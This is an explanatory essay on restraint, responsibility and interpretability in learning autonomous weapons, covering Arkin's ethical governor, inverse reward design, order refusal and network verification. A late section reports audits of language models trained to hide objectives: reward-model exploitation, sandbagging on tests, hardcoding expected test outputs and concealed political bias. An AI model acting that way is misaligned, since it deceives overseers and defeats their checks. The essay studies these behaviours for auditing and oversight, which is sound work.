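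Hua's main evidence that machines find good options which people reject is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so every practice game produced a correct score. Nobody has a comparable score for civilian harm. Developers who want a weapon to minimise that harm still have to build the aim into a reward and a simulator, and they could get either wrong. AlphaGo Zero had also stopped learning by the time it played its matches, so it isn't an example of the in situ learning that Hua defends. Hua accepts that some learning weapons may need human control to comply with the law, and recommends testing them with many different operators.

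Another hopeful argument, made by the philosopher Don Howard in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, is that a robot that does not fear for itself can hold fire when in doubt, where a soldier might rightly shoot in self-defence. But training can produce something with the same effect as fear. If a drone loses points when it is shot down, it learns to protect itself, perhaps by endangering civilians, as the imaginary drone did when it flew low over houses. Developers would have to make the penalty for losing a drone much smaller than the penalty for killing a civilian. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, hold that an ethical weapon must put civilian lives above its own survival, but they admit that nothing guarantees a military would build it that way.

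### The governor and the adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put restraint in a separate component instead of leaving it to training. With funding from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory designed an "ethical governor" that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. According to *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), the governor allows an attack only if the target is identified with enough certainty, no prohibition from the laws of war or the mission's rules applies, and at least one rule requires the attack rather than merely permitting it. The governor then searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if no combination is proportionate.

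In one simulated test, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. Its controller ordered an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. But one rule prohibited attacking targets near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counted as one, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

Somebody had decided beforehand that a cemetery is a cultural landmark. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that applying abstract rules to cases is much harder than it seems, because people do it without noticing. He adds that soldiers who break the laws of war usually understand what those laws require, an understanding that machines have generally not achieved. Arkin and colleagues also assume that sensors can identify targets accurately and estimate the uncertainty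 of each identification, though they acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

A second component, the "ethical adaptor", responds to the results of attacks. It keeps a running number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. In their worked example, a drone drops a guided bomb that it expects to harm no civilians. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. The adaptor then adds

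0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

to the guilt score. Each death counts for 1 point, the underestimate of casualties for 50 and the underestimate of damage to buildings for 25. The factor 0.75 applies to missions of medium importance. It would be 1 for an unimportant mission and 0.5 for a very important one. The new total exceeds the limit for guided bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The drone attacks its next target with missiles, again kills more noncombatants than it predicted, and reaches the maximum of 100. The adaptor then switches off every weapon, and the drone can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. During a mission the score can only rise, so the drone cannot regain a weapon unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

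Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, but with these weights the adaptor has the odd feature of responding mainly to errors of prediction. Those errors contributed 56.25 points and the two deaths 1.5. If the drone had predicted the deaths and the damage to the building, and the target had been important enough to permit both, the adaptor would have added only 1.5 points and the drone would probably have kept its bombs. Losing the most destructive weapon also doesn't always protect civilians, because a smaller, less accurate weapon could do more harm than the bomb it replaces.

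Neither component contains a trained network. In their 2009 report, Arkin and colleagues explicitly exclude that kind of learning from the ethical parts of the system. They allow only changes to the written list of constraints, made between missions, and the operator can inspect these changes before the next mission. The adaptor's design includes a review after each mission that might add prohibitions to the list, but the laboratory had not built this review by 2012.

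### Can learning run in one direction only?

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, makes a similar distinction for weapons that do learn in the field. He would accept a weapon that learned to recognise protected persons better, but not one that learned to loosen limits set before the mission. Such a rule is attractive because a weapon that errs towards restraint usually just fails to attack a valid target.

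Read strictly, a one-way rule lets the weapon attack a scene after an update only if it would have attacked that scene before. This is easy to guarantee for limits stored outside the network, such as the boundary of the area where the weapon may attack, which is a set of written coordinates that learning does not change. It is harder to guarantee for recognition, because the network uses the same parameters to score every scene, so an update prompted by one kind of scene changes the scores of others.

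In an invented example, a recognizer scores each vehicle for protected status, and the weapon holds fire if the score is 0.5 or above. A white body adds 0.6. A red cross adds 0.5 when fully visible, and proportionally less when mud covers part of it. Of 1,000 protected vehicles in the area, 860 are white ambulances with clear crosses, 100 are green ambulances with 60% of the cross visible, and 40 are white aid lorries without a cross. The weapon holds fire on all of them except the green ambulances, which score 0.3.

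Further training changes the two weights, so that a white body now adds 0.4 and a full cross 0.9. The green ambulances now score 0.54 and the weapon spares them, but the aid lorries' score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and it attacks them. The weapon now recognises 96% of protected vehicles, up from 90%, which is the improvement Boothby would accept. But it would also attack 40 vehicles that the earlier version would have spared. Both changes come from the same update, so a reviewer can only approve or reject them together.

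Developers could enforce the strict rule by keeping the old network on board and allowing an attack only when both versions agree. The weapon would then spare the green ambulances because of the new version and the lorries because of the old one. If every later version also had to agree, the weapon could never attack a scene that an earlier version would have spared. However, wrong decisions to hold fire would also accumulate. If each of ten versions wrongly held fire on its own random 5% of real targets, the weapon would attack only about 60% of them. Later versions also could not correct an earlier one's mistaken restraint. If one version spared everything with a red cross, an enemy could protect tanks by painting crosses on them, and this would work until somebody removed that version.

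Learning can weaken even Arkin's written prohibitions. The rule about cultural landmarks applies only if the perception software detects a landmark. If that software is a trained network and an update makes it miss cemeteries, the weapon becomes less restrained even though nobody has changed the rule.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Another way to get restraint is to have the system treat its reward as uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, interpreted in light of the situations they wrote it for.

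In their example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The designers prefer it to stay on paths and off the grass, and they develop the reward on maps with only these two kinds of ground. The robot then goes to a place with lava, which the designers forgot about.

Write r for the written reward and t for a possible true one. The agent assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps:

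P(r | t) ∝ exp(β · V_t(r))

Here V_t(r) is the value, measured by t, of the behaviour that r produces on those maps, and β is how reliably designers choose good rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each t. A t that favours grass becomes improbable, because designers who liked grass would not have chosen a reward that kept the robot on the paths. But two versions of t that differ only about lava give the same V_t(r), since the maps had no lava, so the written reward leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

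As an example with invented numbers, suppose reaching the goal earns 20 points and each path square crossed subtracts 1. The direct route crosses two path squares and three lava squares, while a detour crosses eight path squares. The written reward neither adds nor subtracts points for lava. The agent assigns equal probability to true scores of +10, 0 and −10 per lava square.

| True score per lava square | Direct route over lava | Detour |
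|---|---|---|
| +10 | 48 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| −10 | −12 | 12 |

An agent that follows the written reward crosses the lava, because crossing scores 18 points and the detour scores 12. An agent that averages over its uncertainty also crosses, because the three results for lava average 18, so uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent cautious here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a rule that the agent must choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulated grids, agents with this rule entered the lava much less often than agents that took the written reward literally.

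A weapon designed in this way might hold fire on a field hospital if its simulator had never contained one. But it would first have to detect that the hospital was new, and a recognizer that confidently classified the tents as army tents would not flag them as unfamiliar. Worst-case planning also avoids harmless novelties, so an enemy could hide behind any shape or paint missing from the training scenes. Finally, the method needs a safe alternative, such as the detour, and a weapon that defends a ship against missiles has none because holding fire may kill the crew.

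Much of the later work asks designers for more input. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the agent ask designers to choose between possible rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has it propose new environments in which the current reward might fail. In related work on language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains several models of the reward and uses the lowest score among them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the models can make the same error. That could easily happen with lava if every model learned from maps that had none. No public account describes a weapon that uses any of these methods.

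### Refusing an order

In 2009, Arkin and colleagues gave "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether an autonomous weapon should refuse an unethical order, because soldiers too must obey only lawful orders. In their design, a component called the governor blocks a prohibited attack and shows the operator which prohibition applied. A person may override the governor but must explicitly accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues would allow an override only in the face of an imminent catastrophe. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would also receive a message, which "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

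When the governor blocks an order, it is carrying out an earlier instruction from whoever wrote its prohibitions, which is not quite refusal in the ordinary sense. Schieman contrasts an instruction in a computer program with a mother's rule about putting dishes in the dishwasher. A child can disobey the mother and face the consequences, but the computer cannot disobey the program. The disagreement over a blocked order is therefore between the commander in the field and the people who wrote the prohibitions.

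If a weapon learned when to refuse orders, there would be no list of the cases in which it would refuse. The University of Oxford essay on learning weapons raises two worries. The weapon may fail to refuse unjust acts, or a part in an unjust war, because it has learned that they are the most expedient way to its goal. It may also refuse just orders. The first failure could happen without malice or reasoning. If a simulator awards points for every enemy soldier hit and includes none who surrender, the weapon won't learn to spare those who do. The second could happen if the weapon learned to treat anything that often accompanies unlawful orders as a sign that an order is unlawful. For example, a weapon trained on scenes in which orders to fire near a church were nearly always unlawful might refuse to engage a sniper shooting from the church tower.

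A weapon that obeys fewer unlawful orders tends to refuse more lawful ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and that a trained detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the lawful ones. The weapon then refuses about 59 orders, about 50 of them lawful. Officers who find that five refusals in six are mistaken will get used to overriding them, including the nine that are correct. Arkin's governor at least lets an officer read which prohibition applied and check it, whereas a trained detector gives only a score.

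### Whose judgement is a learned consideration?

A person who weighs civilian lives badly is to blame for that judgement, but when a weapon learns to weigh them badly, it may not be obvious who is to blame. Andreas Matthias made this point about learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that we hold people responsible for a machine because they control it. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning, so its operator lacks the necessary control, and it would be unjust to blame the operator for what it does. Matthias exempts systems built from explicit facts and rules, because people can check and correct those.

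Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, describes a hypothetical army that sends 50 weapons of one model to a war around the Persian Gulf. One of them has already fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses of a certain kind. A lieutenant in Sana'a orders it to strike any sniper nests it detects, an order he has given to other units without trouble. The weapon fires on a house like those in the Caucasus and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house useless to a sniper. Under the law, an officer answers for such an attack only if he knew or should have known that it was likely. Scherer argues that to foresee it, the lieutenant would have needed to know how the model works and what this unit had learned, and that an officer is unlikely to know what the unit had learned.

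Freezing the weapon removes that second requirement. Fifty frozen weapons with the same parameters follow the same rule, so what an army learns about one holds for all. Officers may still be unable to foresee what the rule will do in a new street, but they know this. Anyone who fields the weapon anyway takes a known risk with others' lives, and we often blame people for that. This is a better moral answer to Matthias than a legal one. As Hua notes, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events, and knowing of a vague risk is not enough.

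Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) uses the gap to argue against using such weapons at all. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does this for its own reasons, not through malfunction or mistaken identity. Perhaps it judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for destroyed robots. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each. The programmers could not control what the machine would decide, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. He argues that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so using the machine is wrong.

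Arkin and colleagues reply that somebody can take responsibility in advance. Their "responsibility advisor" shows the operator every rule that obliges the weapon to use lethal force on a mission and explains it, and the operator must tick a box to accept each one. They add that few people consider cruise missiles or the Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun, unethical, although both use lethal force autonomously to some degree. But the operator can review these rules because they are written in words. Arkin and colleagues exclude learning robots from their claim that people can know and inspect what the robot believes. Such robots may act on considerations that nobody has found, which an operator therefore cannot review and accept in advance.

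Sparrow's machine also differs from any weapon described in public because it understands that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for a reason. A drone with a trained recognizer would more probably bomb them because men with raised hands still look like soldiers. In that case, we can ask the developers why no test included a surrender. NDU Press (2020) argues that the responsibility gap and similar objections do not make such weapons inherently evil, though it accepts that the weapons create their own hazards. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further and argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, which governments can influence by regulating their design, rather than who is responsible.

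In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow is inconsistent in describing a machine that makes real decisions but cannot be held responsible for them. If the machine really decides, it is an agent and can bear responsibility; otherwise, its apparent decisions are those of the people who designed, programmed and deployed it, even if it is hard to say who contributed what. This argument is persuasive for the funeral and the cemetery, where somebody wrote the rule that stopped the attack. It is less persuasive for the weapon that learned to attack radar emitters, because its developers labelled military vehicles and never decided that an emitter should count as a target. They did decide which scenes to train on and when to stop testing. So they may be fully to blame for the destroyed weather station, but only for running the risk, because no person judged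 the station to be a target.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), object even to a machine that always chooses correctly. Their first argument is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so no programmer can write it down. Nobody has to write the rule for a trained network, but the network learns from labels and rewards that people chose, and it may copy their verdicts without reproducing whatever made those verdicts right. Their second argument is that killing in war should be done for the right reasons. We would be uneasy about a soldier who attacked only lawful targets but acted out of racial hatred, and a machine has no moral reasons at all. Robillard replies that the reasons that count are those of the people behind the machine, as they are with a rifle. One could also reply that civilians care more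 about surviving than about why they were spared, and Purves and colleagues themselves accept that large enough benefits could outweigh their objection.

The second argument matters in practice even to someone who rejects it as moral philosophy. The drone that holds fire in cluttered scenes spares people in markets only because of the clutter. A commander who watched it hold fire at every market for a year might conclude that it had learned to avoid civilians, and he could not tell from that record that it might fire on a family in an empty field.

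## Can anyone read the rule a network has learned?

A commander who has spent a year watching a drone hold fire at markets has only its behaviour to go on. Its developers have every parameter of the network, and so the whole rule, but reading the parameters would not help them because hardly any means anything by itself. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI in weapons, Kwik and van Engers give two reasons why such a rule is hard to understand. People cannot picture a function of 17 variables, and a deep network can pass its input through thousands of neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic, none of which determines the output alone.

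They add that opacity comes in degrees. An outsider can at least rank the inputs roughly by importance for some networks, but not for others. Interpretability methods try to provide more than a rough ranking, and different methods recover different things.

### One decision or the whole rule

An explanation of one decision gives the reason for a single output, such as why a drone dived at a particular tank, while a description of the rule covers every input the system might meet. Developers can have a correct explanation for each of a hundred decisions and still not know the rule that produced them.

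The invented weapon that learned from radar emitters and military vehicles shows why. In a scene that contains both, the rules "attack emitters", "attack only where there is both" and "attack where there is either" all lead to an attack. Suppose a tester removes one object at a time and runs the network again. If the rule requires both objects, removing either one stops the attack. If the rule is to attack emitters, only removing the emitter stops it. If either object is enough, neither removal stops the attack, so the tester's explanation lists neither object, even though the weapon would attack every lone emitter in the harbour. To find that out, she has to remove both objects together or look at other scenes.

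An explanation can also be plausible, in that it convinces people, without being faithful to what the network computes. We can test faithfulness by checking whether predictions based on the explanation are correct. If a drone dived because of a white cylinder, painting the cylinder green should change what the drone does. Kwik and van Engers want explanations to be accurate as well as persuasive, since users should trust a weapon because they understand how it works, not out of blind faith. A convincing but false explanation may be worse for a supervisor than none, because it gives him a reason to stop checking.

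### Heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of a picture that most affected one decision. The simplest way to make one is to cover a patch of the picture with grey, run the network again, note how far its score falls, and repeat for every patch. A faster way uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how quickly the score f changes as pixel xᵢ gets slightly brighter. Pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map.

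Suppose a recognizer gives a photograph of a petrol station a score of 0.9 for "propane tank". Covering the tank lowers the score to 0.7, and covering the pump canopy beside it lowers the score to 0.3. Within minutes, the developers have learned that the recognizer relies more on the canopy than on the tank, and they can collect pictures of tanks without canopies.

Other heat maps explain very little. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who presented two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar. Someone who saw only the husky map could think that the network had good reasons for its answer, even though the map for an absurd answer looked almost the same.

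A more systematic test replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones. The randomized network has learned nothing, so a map of what the trained network relied on should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps were mostly tracing edges in the photograph, which look convincing to people because objects have edges. Plain gradient maps passed. Developers now know to run this check, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the training in some way.

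Even a faithful heat map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not what the network responded to there. If a model marked a school as a target, the map would probably be bright over the building whether or not the model had recognised it as a school.

### Copying a controller into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, if the opponent is closer than 900 metres and to the left, the aircraft banks left. People can read a small tree from top to bottom, so developers can try to describe a network's whole decision rule by training a tree to imitate the network.

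Developers first run the network in a simulator, record each situation with the action the network chose, and fit a decision tree to these pairs. The first tree usually does badly because its small mistakes lead to situations the network never reached, so the records contain no examples of them. The developers therefore run the tree, record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and fit a new tree to all the records. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also gave extra weight to situations where a wrong move does the most harm. Their trees did as well as the original networks in several small control tasks, and they proved that their tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses.

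These tasks had a few inputs with plain meanings, such as the position of a ball. A recognizer's inputs are pixels, and a decision tree that tests whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.3 is no easier to understand than the network.

The copy may also be wrong in the rare scenes the auditor most needs to understand, even when its overall rate of agreement with the network is high. In the earlier example of 1,000 training scenes with emitters and vehicles, the network might have learned "attack emitters" while the tree that imitates it learned "attack only where both are present". They disagree only on the ten scenes with a lone emitter, so the tree matches the network in 99% of the scenes. An auditor who reads the tree will report that the weapon never attacks without a military vehicle present. But in the harbour region the network attacks 300 lone emitters, and the tree is wrong about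 all of them.

Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the network in the laboratory and putting the tree in the weapon, so that the rule people read is the one the weapon uses. Kwik and van Engers include models that are interpretable from the outset among the options open to states, and they accept that such models can reduce performance. The loss may be acceptable for flying an aircraft on a few measured quantities, but nobody has a readable model that recognizes targets in pictures nearly as well as a network does.

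### Looking for a goal or a plan inside the network

When an agent acts over many steps, developers would like to know what outcome it is working towards. They can look for one in the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and action. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something about the situation, such as which square the cheese is on. If the probe succeeds, the network carries that information.

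A drone's network may encode the colour of the sky without that information affecting anything the drone does. So researchers also test whether a network uses the information it encodes. They change the activations that seem to represent cheese in one place so that they represent it in another, and watch whether the mouse goes to the new place. If it does, that part of the network affects where the mouse goes.

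In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues examined a network of the kind that had learned to run to the corner of the maze. They found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese, and by editing these they could partly steer the mouse. The network had several goals, and which one it pursued depended on the circumstances, so an auditor could not accurately describe it as seeking only the cheese or only the corner. Bush and colleagues went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied an agent with no built-in planner that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using probes, they could predict from the agent's activations where it would push the boxes several moves later, and when they edited those activations, the agent followed the edited plan.

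This is the closest anyone has come to reading a learned goal directly, and it bears on a question the dogfights left open. In principle, the same method could show whether Falco's network encoded "attack from the front" as a goal or merely computed the fastest way to do damage. But mazes and box puzzles are very simple environments, and a probe can find only what its makers train it to find. The researchers already knew about the cheese when they trained their probe. In the example of the drone that held fire in cluttered scenes, the developers would have had to suspect that clutter mattered before they could build a probe for it, so they would not have known to probe for a value that nobody foresaw.

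Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with that. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers don't choose the features beforehand. They look at which inputs activate each feature and name it afterwards, so the name is still a guess, whether a person or another model produces it.

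### Proving something about every input

Formal verification replaces the search for an explanation with a proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the difference from testing plainly: a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a given region. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the property that its output must have, the claim to prove is

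for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. If it finds one, the developers know which input breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

A verifier can prove a property of a network for infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is y = a + b, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. If x is positive or zero, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x between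 −1 and 1.

The difficulty is the number of splits. Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good verifiers rule out most of these in large groups. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. It also notes that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

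The field's standard example is a set of 45 small networks that researchers trained to give the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks, each of which has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers about the state of the aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice on turning, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. In 2017, researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is, roughly, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that all is clear. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 proofs to attempt. In the original work these took from seconds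 to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes for each.

ACAS Xu suits this method because its five inputs are numbers with known meanings. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a set of ranges for those numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all pictures that show a surrendering soldier. For networks that classify pictures, researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness, which means that no change smaller than some ε to a particular correctly classified picture alters the network's answer. The competition's entries involve large networks and small changes.

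| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The advice on turning obeys the written properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer survives a change of 1/255 in the brightness of any pixels |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The answer survives a camera movement of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
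| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The answer survives small changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2025 competition, but a network can be entered even if no verifier can prove much about it. The people who proposed more modern designs had to shrink them so that verifiers could handle them. The vision transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The entry closest to a drone's recognizer was a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. It worked on images 52 pixels wide, and verifiers had to check whether at least one of its boxes would still identify the same object after a small disturbance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026)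 reports on the following year's contest in Lisbon, which again compared verifiers by how large a network they could handle and how fast they were.

Engineers can get around the problem of pictures by putting a second network in front of the first. In an entry about an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, a generator network turns four numbers into a picture, and the controller responds to the picture. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. This lets engineers state properties in terms of position and angle. But just as a guarantee from a simulator without weather stations doesn't cover weather stations, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

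Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers give 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. By the strictest count, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to back them up with a counterexample. Most of these errors came from SobolBox, which samples many inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, so its proofs are really tests. When the organisers allowed a margin of one millionth for rounding, another 382 of its claims turned out to be false. They allowed the margin because they found, for the first time, that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, since the two rounded their arithmetic differently. A developer who proves a property on a server and then loads the network onto a drone's chip would have to rule out this discrepancy.

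Within those limits, a proof is the only one of these methods that gives certainty about inputs nobody has tried. But it doesn't reveal the rule, because it establishes only the property that somebody specified. A recognizer that marks ambulances near trenches could be provably robust around every picture in its training set. The proof would show that a speck of dust doesn't change the recognizer's output, even if that output is wrong.

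### Auditors who did not know what to look for

The fairest test of whether interpretability can uncover a value nobody foresaw is one in which the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high ratings by exploiting known flaws in the automatic raters used in training, and then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches through the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective.

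Only one team was in that position, so its failure could be bad luck. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in another audit from 2025, in which the auditors could not identify from the outside which models were deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent audit them. One model secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Each behaviour had four models because the experimenters used two ways to instil it, example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and two methods, one milder and one tougher, to train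 the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, succeeding if any of them was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued. Tools that did use the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the strongest of these was a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, while sparse autoencoders helped little overall with any group of models. On models that had been through the tougher training against confession, tools that used internals slightly lowered the average success rate. On the hardest group, the average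 success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Examining a model's internals often gave the agent the right clue, but the agent still didn't reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave a good hint by picking out features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never tried what would have exposed the cheating. On another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight, while tools that needed fewer resources raised it to 15.

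These rates overstate how well the auditor would do in a real review. It knew that every model had something to find, and it was allowed ten guesses, while a real reviewer would have to act on one. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they planted each behaviour by narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops over the whole of training. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by present standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues.

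The results apply only partly to military systems. An army that buys a general-purpose model to sort satellite photographs could audit it in much this way. But the tools that did best all work by getting a model to write, and a drone's recognizer only takes in a picture and outputs boxes and scores. Without looking inside it, an auditor can only test it statistically, by showing it more pictures. For small recognizers, methods that examine the network's internals therefore have fewer good alternatives than AuditBench suggests. There is also less evidence that these methods work on such recognizers, since no public account describes a blind audit of a weapon's network.

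### Do weapons need explainable AI?

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to military AI. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks its value is easily exaggerated. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so there is nothing to explain. When a weapon fights without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. A list prepared beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate.

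Wood sees two further dangers with supervised weapons. An officer with only a few seconds to decide may mistake a heat map for a justification. Commanders may also come to think that anyone who can read the explanations can handle the weapon, which would reduce explainability to a formality. Wood would prefer each system to work with a dedicated handler, as an assault dog does. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but a stranger with a written description of all six would still just see a dog sniffing. He also discusses Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down with 290 people on board. He says better explanations of the ship's combat system would not have prevented it, because the failure lay in how the crew worked with the system and with other units.

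Kwik and van Engers conclude that a state that uses fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law of armed conflict. This seems to contradict Wood, but they agree with him about the officer in the field. They think it unreasonable to ask a commander to interpret an algorithm while lives are at stake. The commander needs to be able to foresee what the weapon will do in the situation at hand, and clear instructions can make that possible. Wood agrees with them that explanations help engineers design weapons and find faults.

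They disagree about the stage before the weapon reaches that officer. Wood thinks that long training, hard testing and a good handler can make an opaque weapon predictable enough to use. Kwik and van Engers doubt that tests alone can support this, since real inputs may differ from anything in the training data. They compare a developer to an examiner who asks students to show their working, because a right answer doesn't prove that a student has understood the question. They also want the weapon's users to be told about weaknesses found at this stage. After a Patriot battery shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, investigators traced part of the failure to weaknesses that nobody had looked for properly during design, so the operators didn't know about them.

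They also differ about what has to happen after a mistake. Wood thinks an explanation makes it quicker to find the fault, and that it is reasonable to hold the handler responsible. Kwik and van Engers start from a legal duty to prevent further violations, which a state can hardly fulfil without knowing the cause. Assigning blame is even harder, which they illustrate with the case of an American trader convicted of manipulating a market with an algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for exactly that function. If he had asked only for profit, and the program had learned by itself that manipulation was profitable, a conviction would have been much less likely. On this view, opacity can shield the people who build and use a weapon, so they benefit from not examining it too closely.

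*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews), goes further and proposes a legal requirement. It cites civilian rules on automated decisions, which require a system to be explicable and also require an answer to people harmed by its decisions. The handler in Wood's proposal and the developer in Kwik and van Engers' don't have to explain anything to the family of someone the weapon killed. A rule for weapons similar to the civilian ones would prohibit some kinds of system and give national reviewers a definite requirement to check in the rest.

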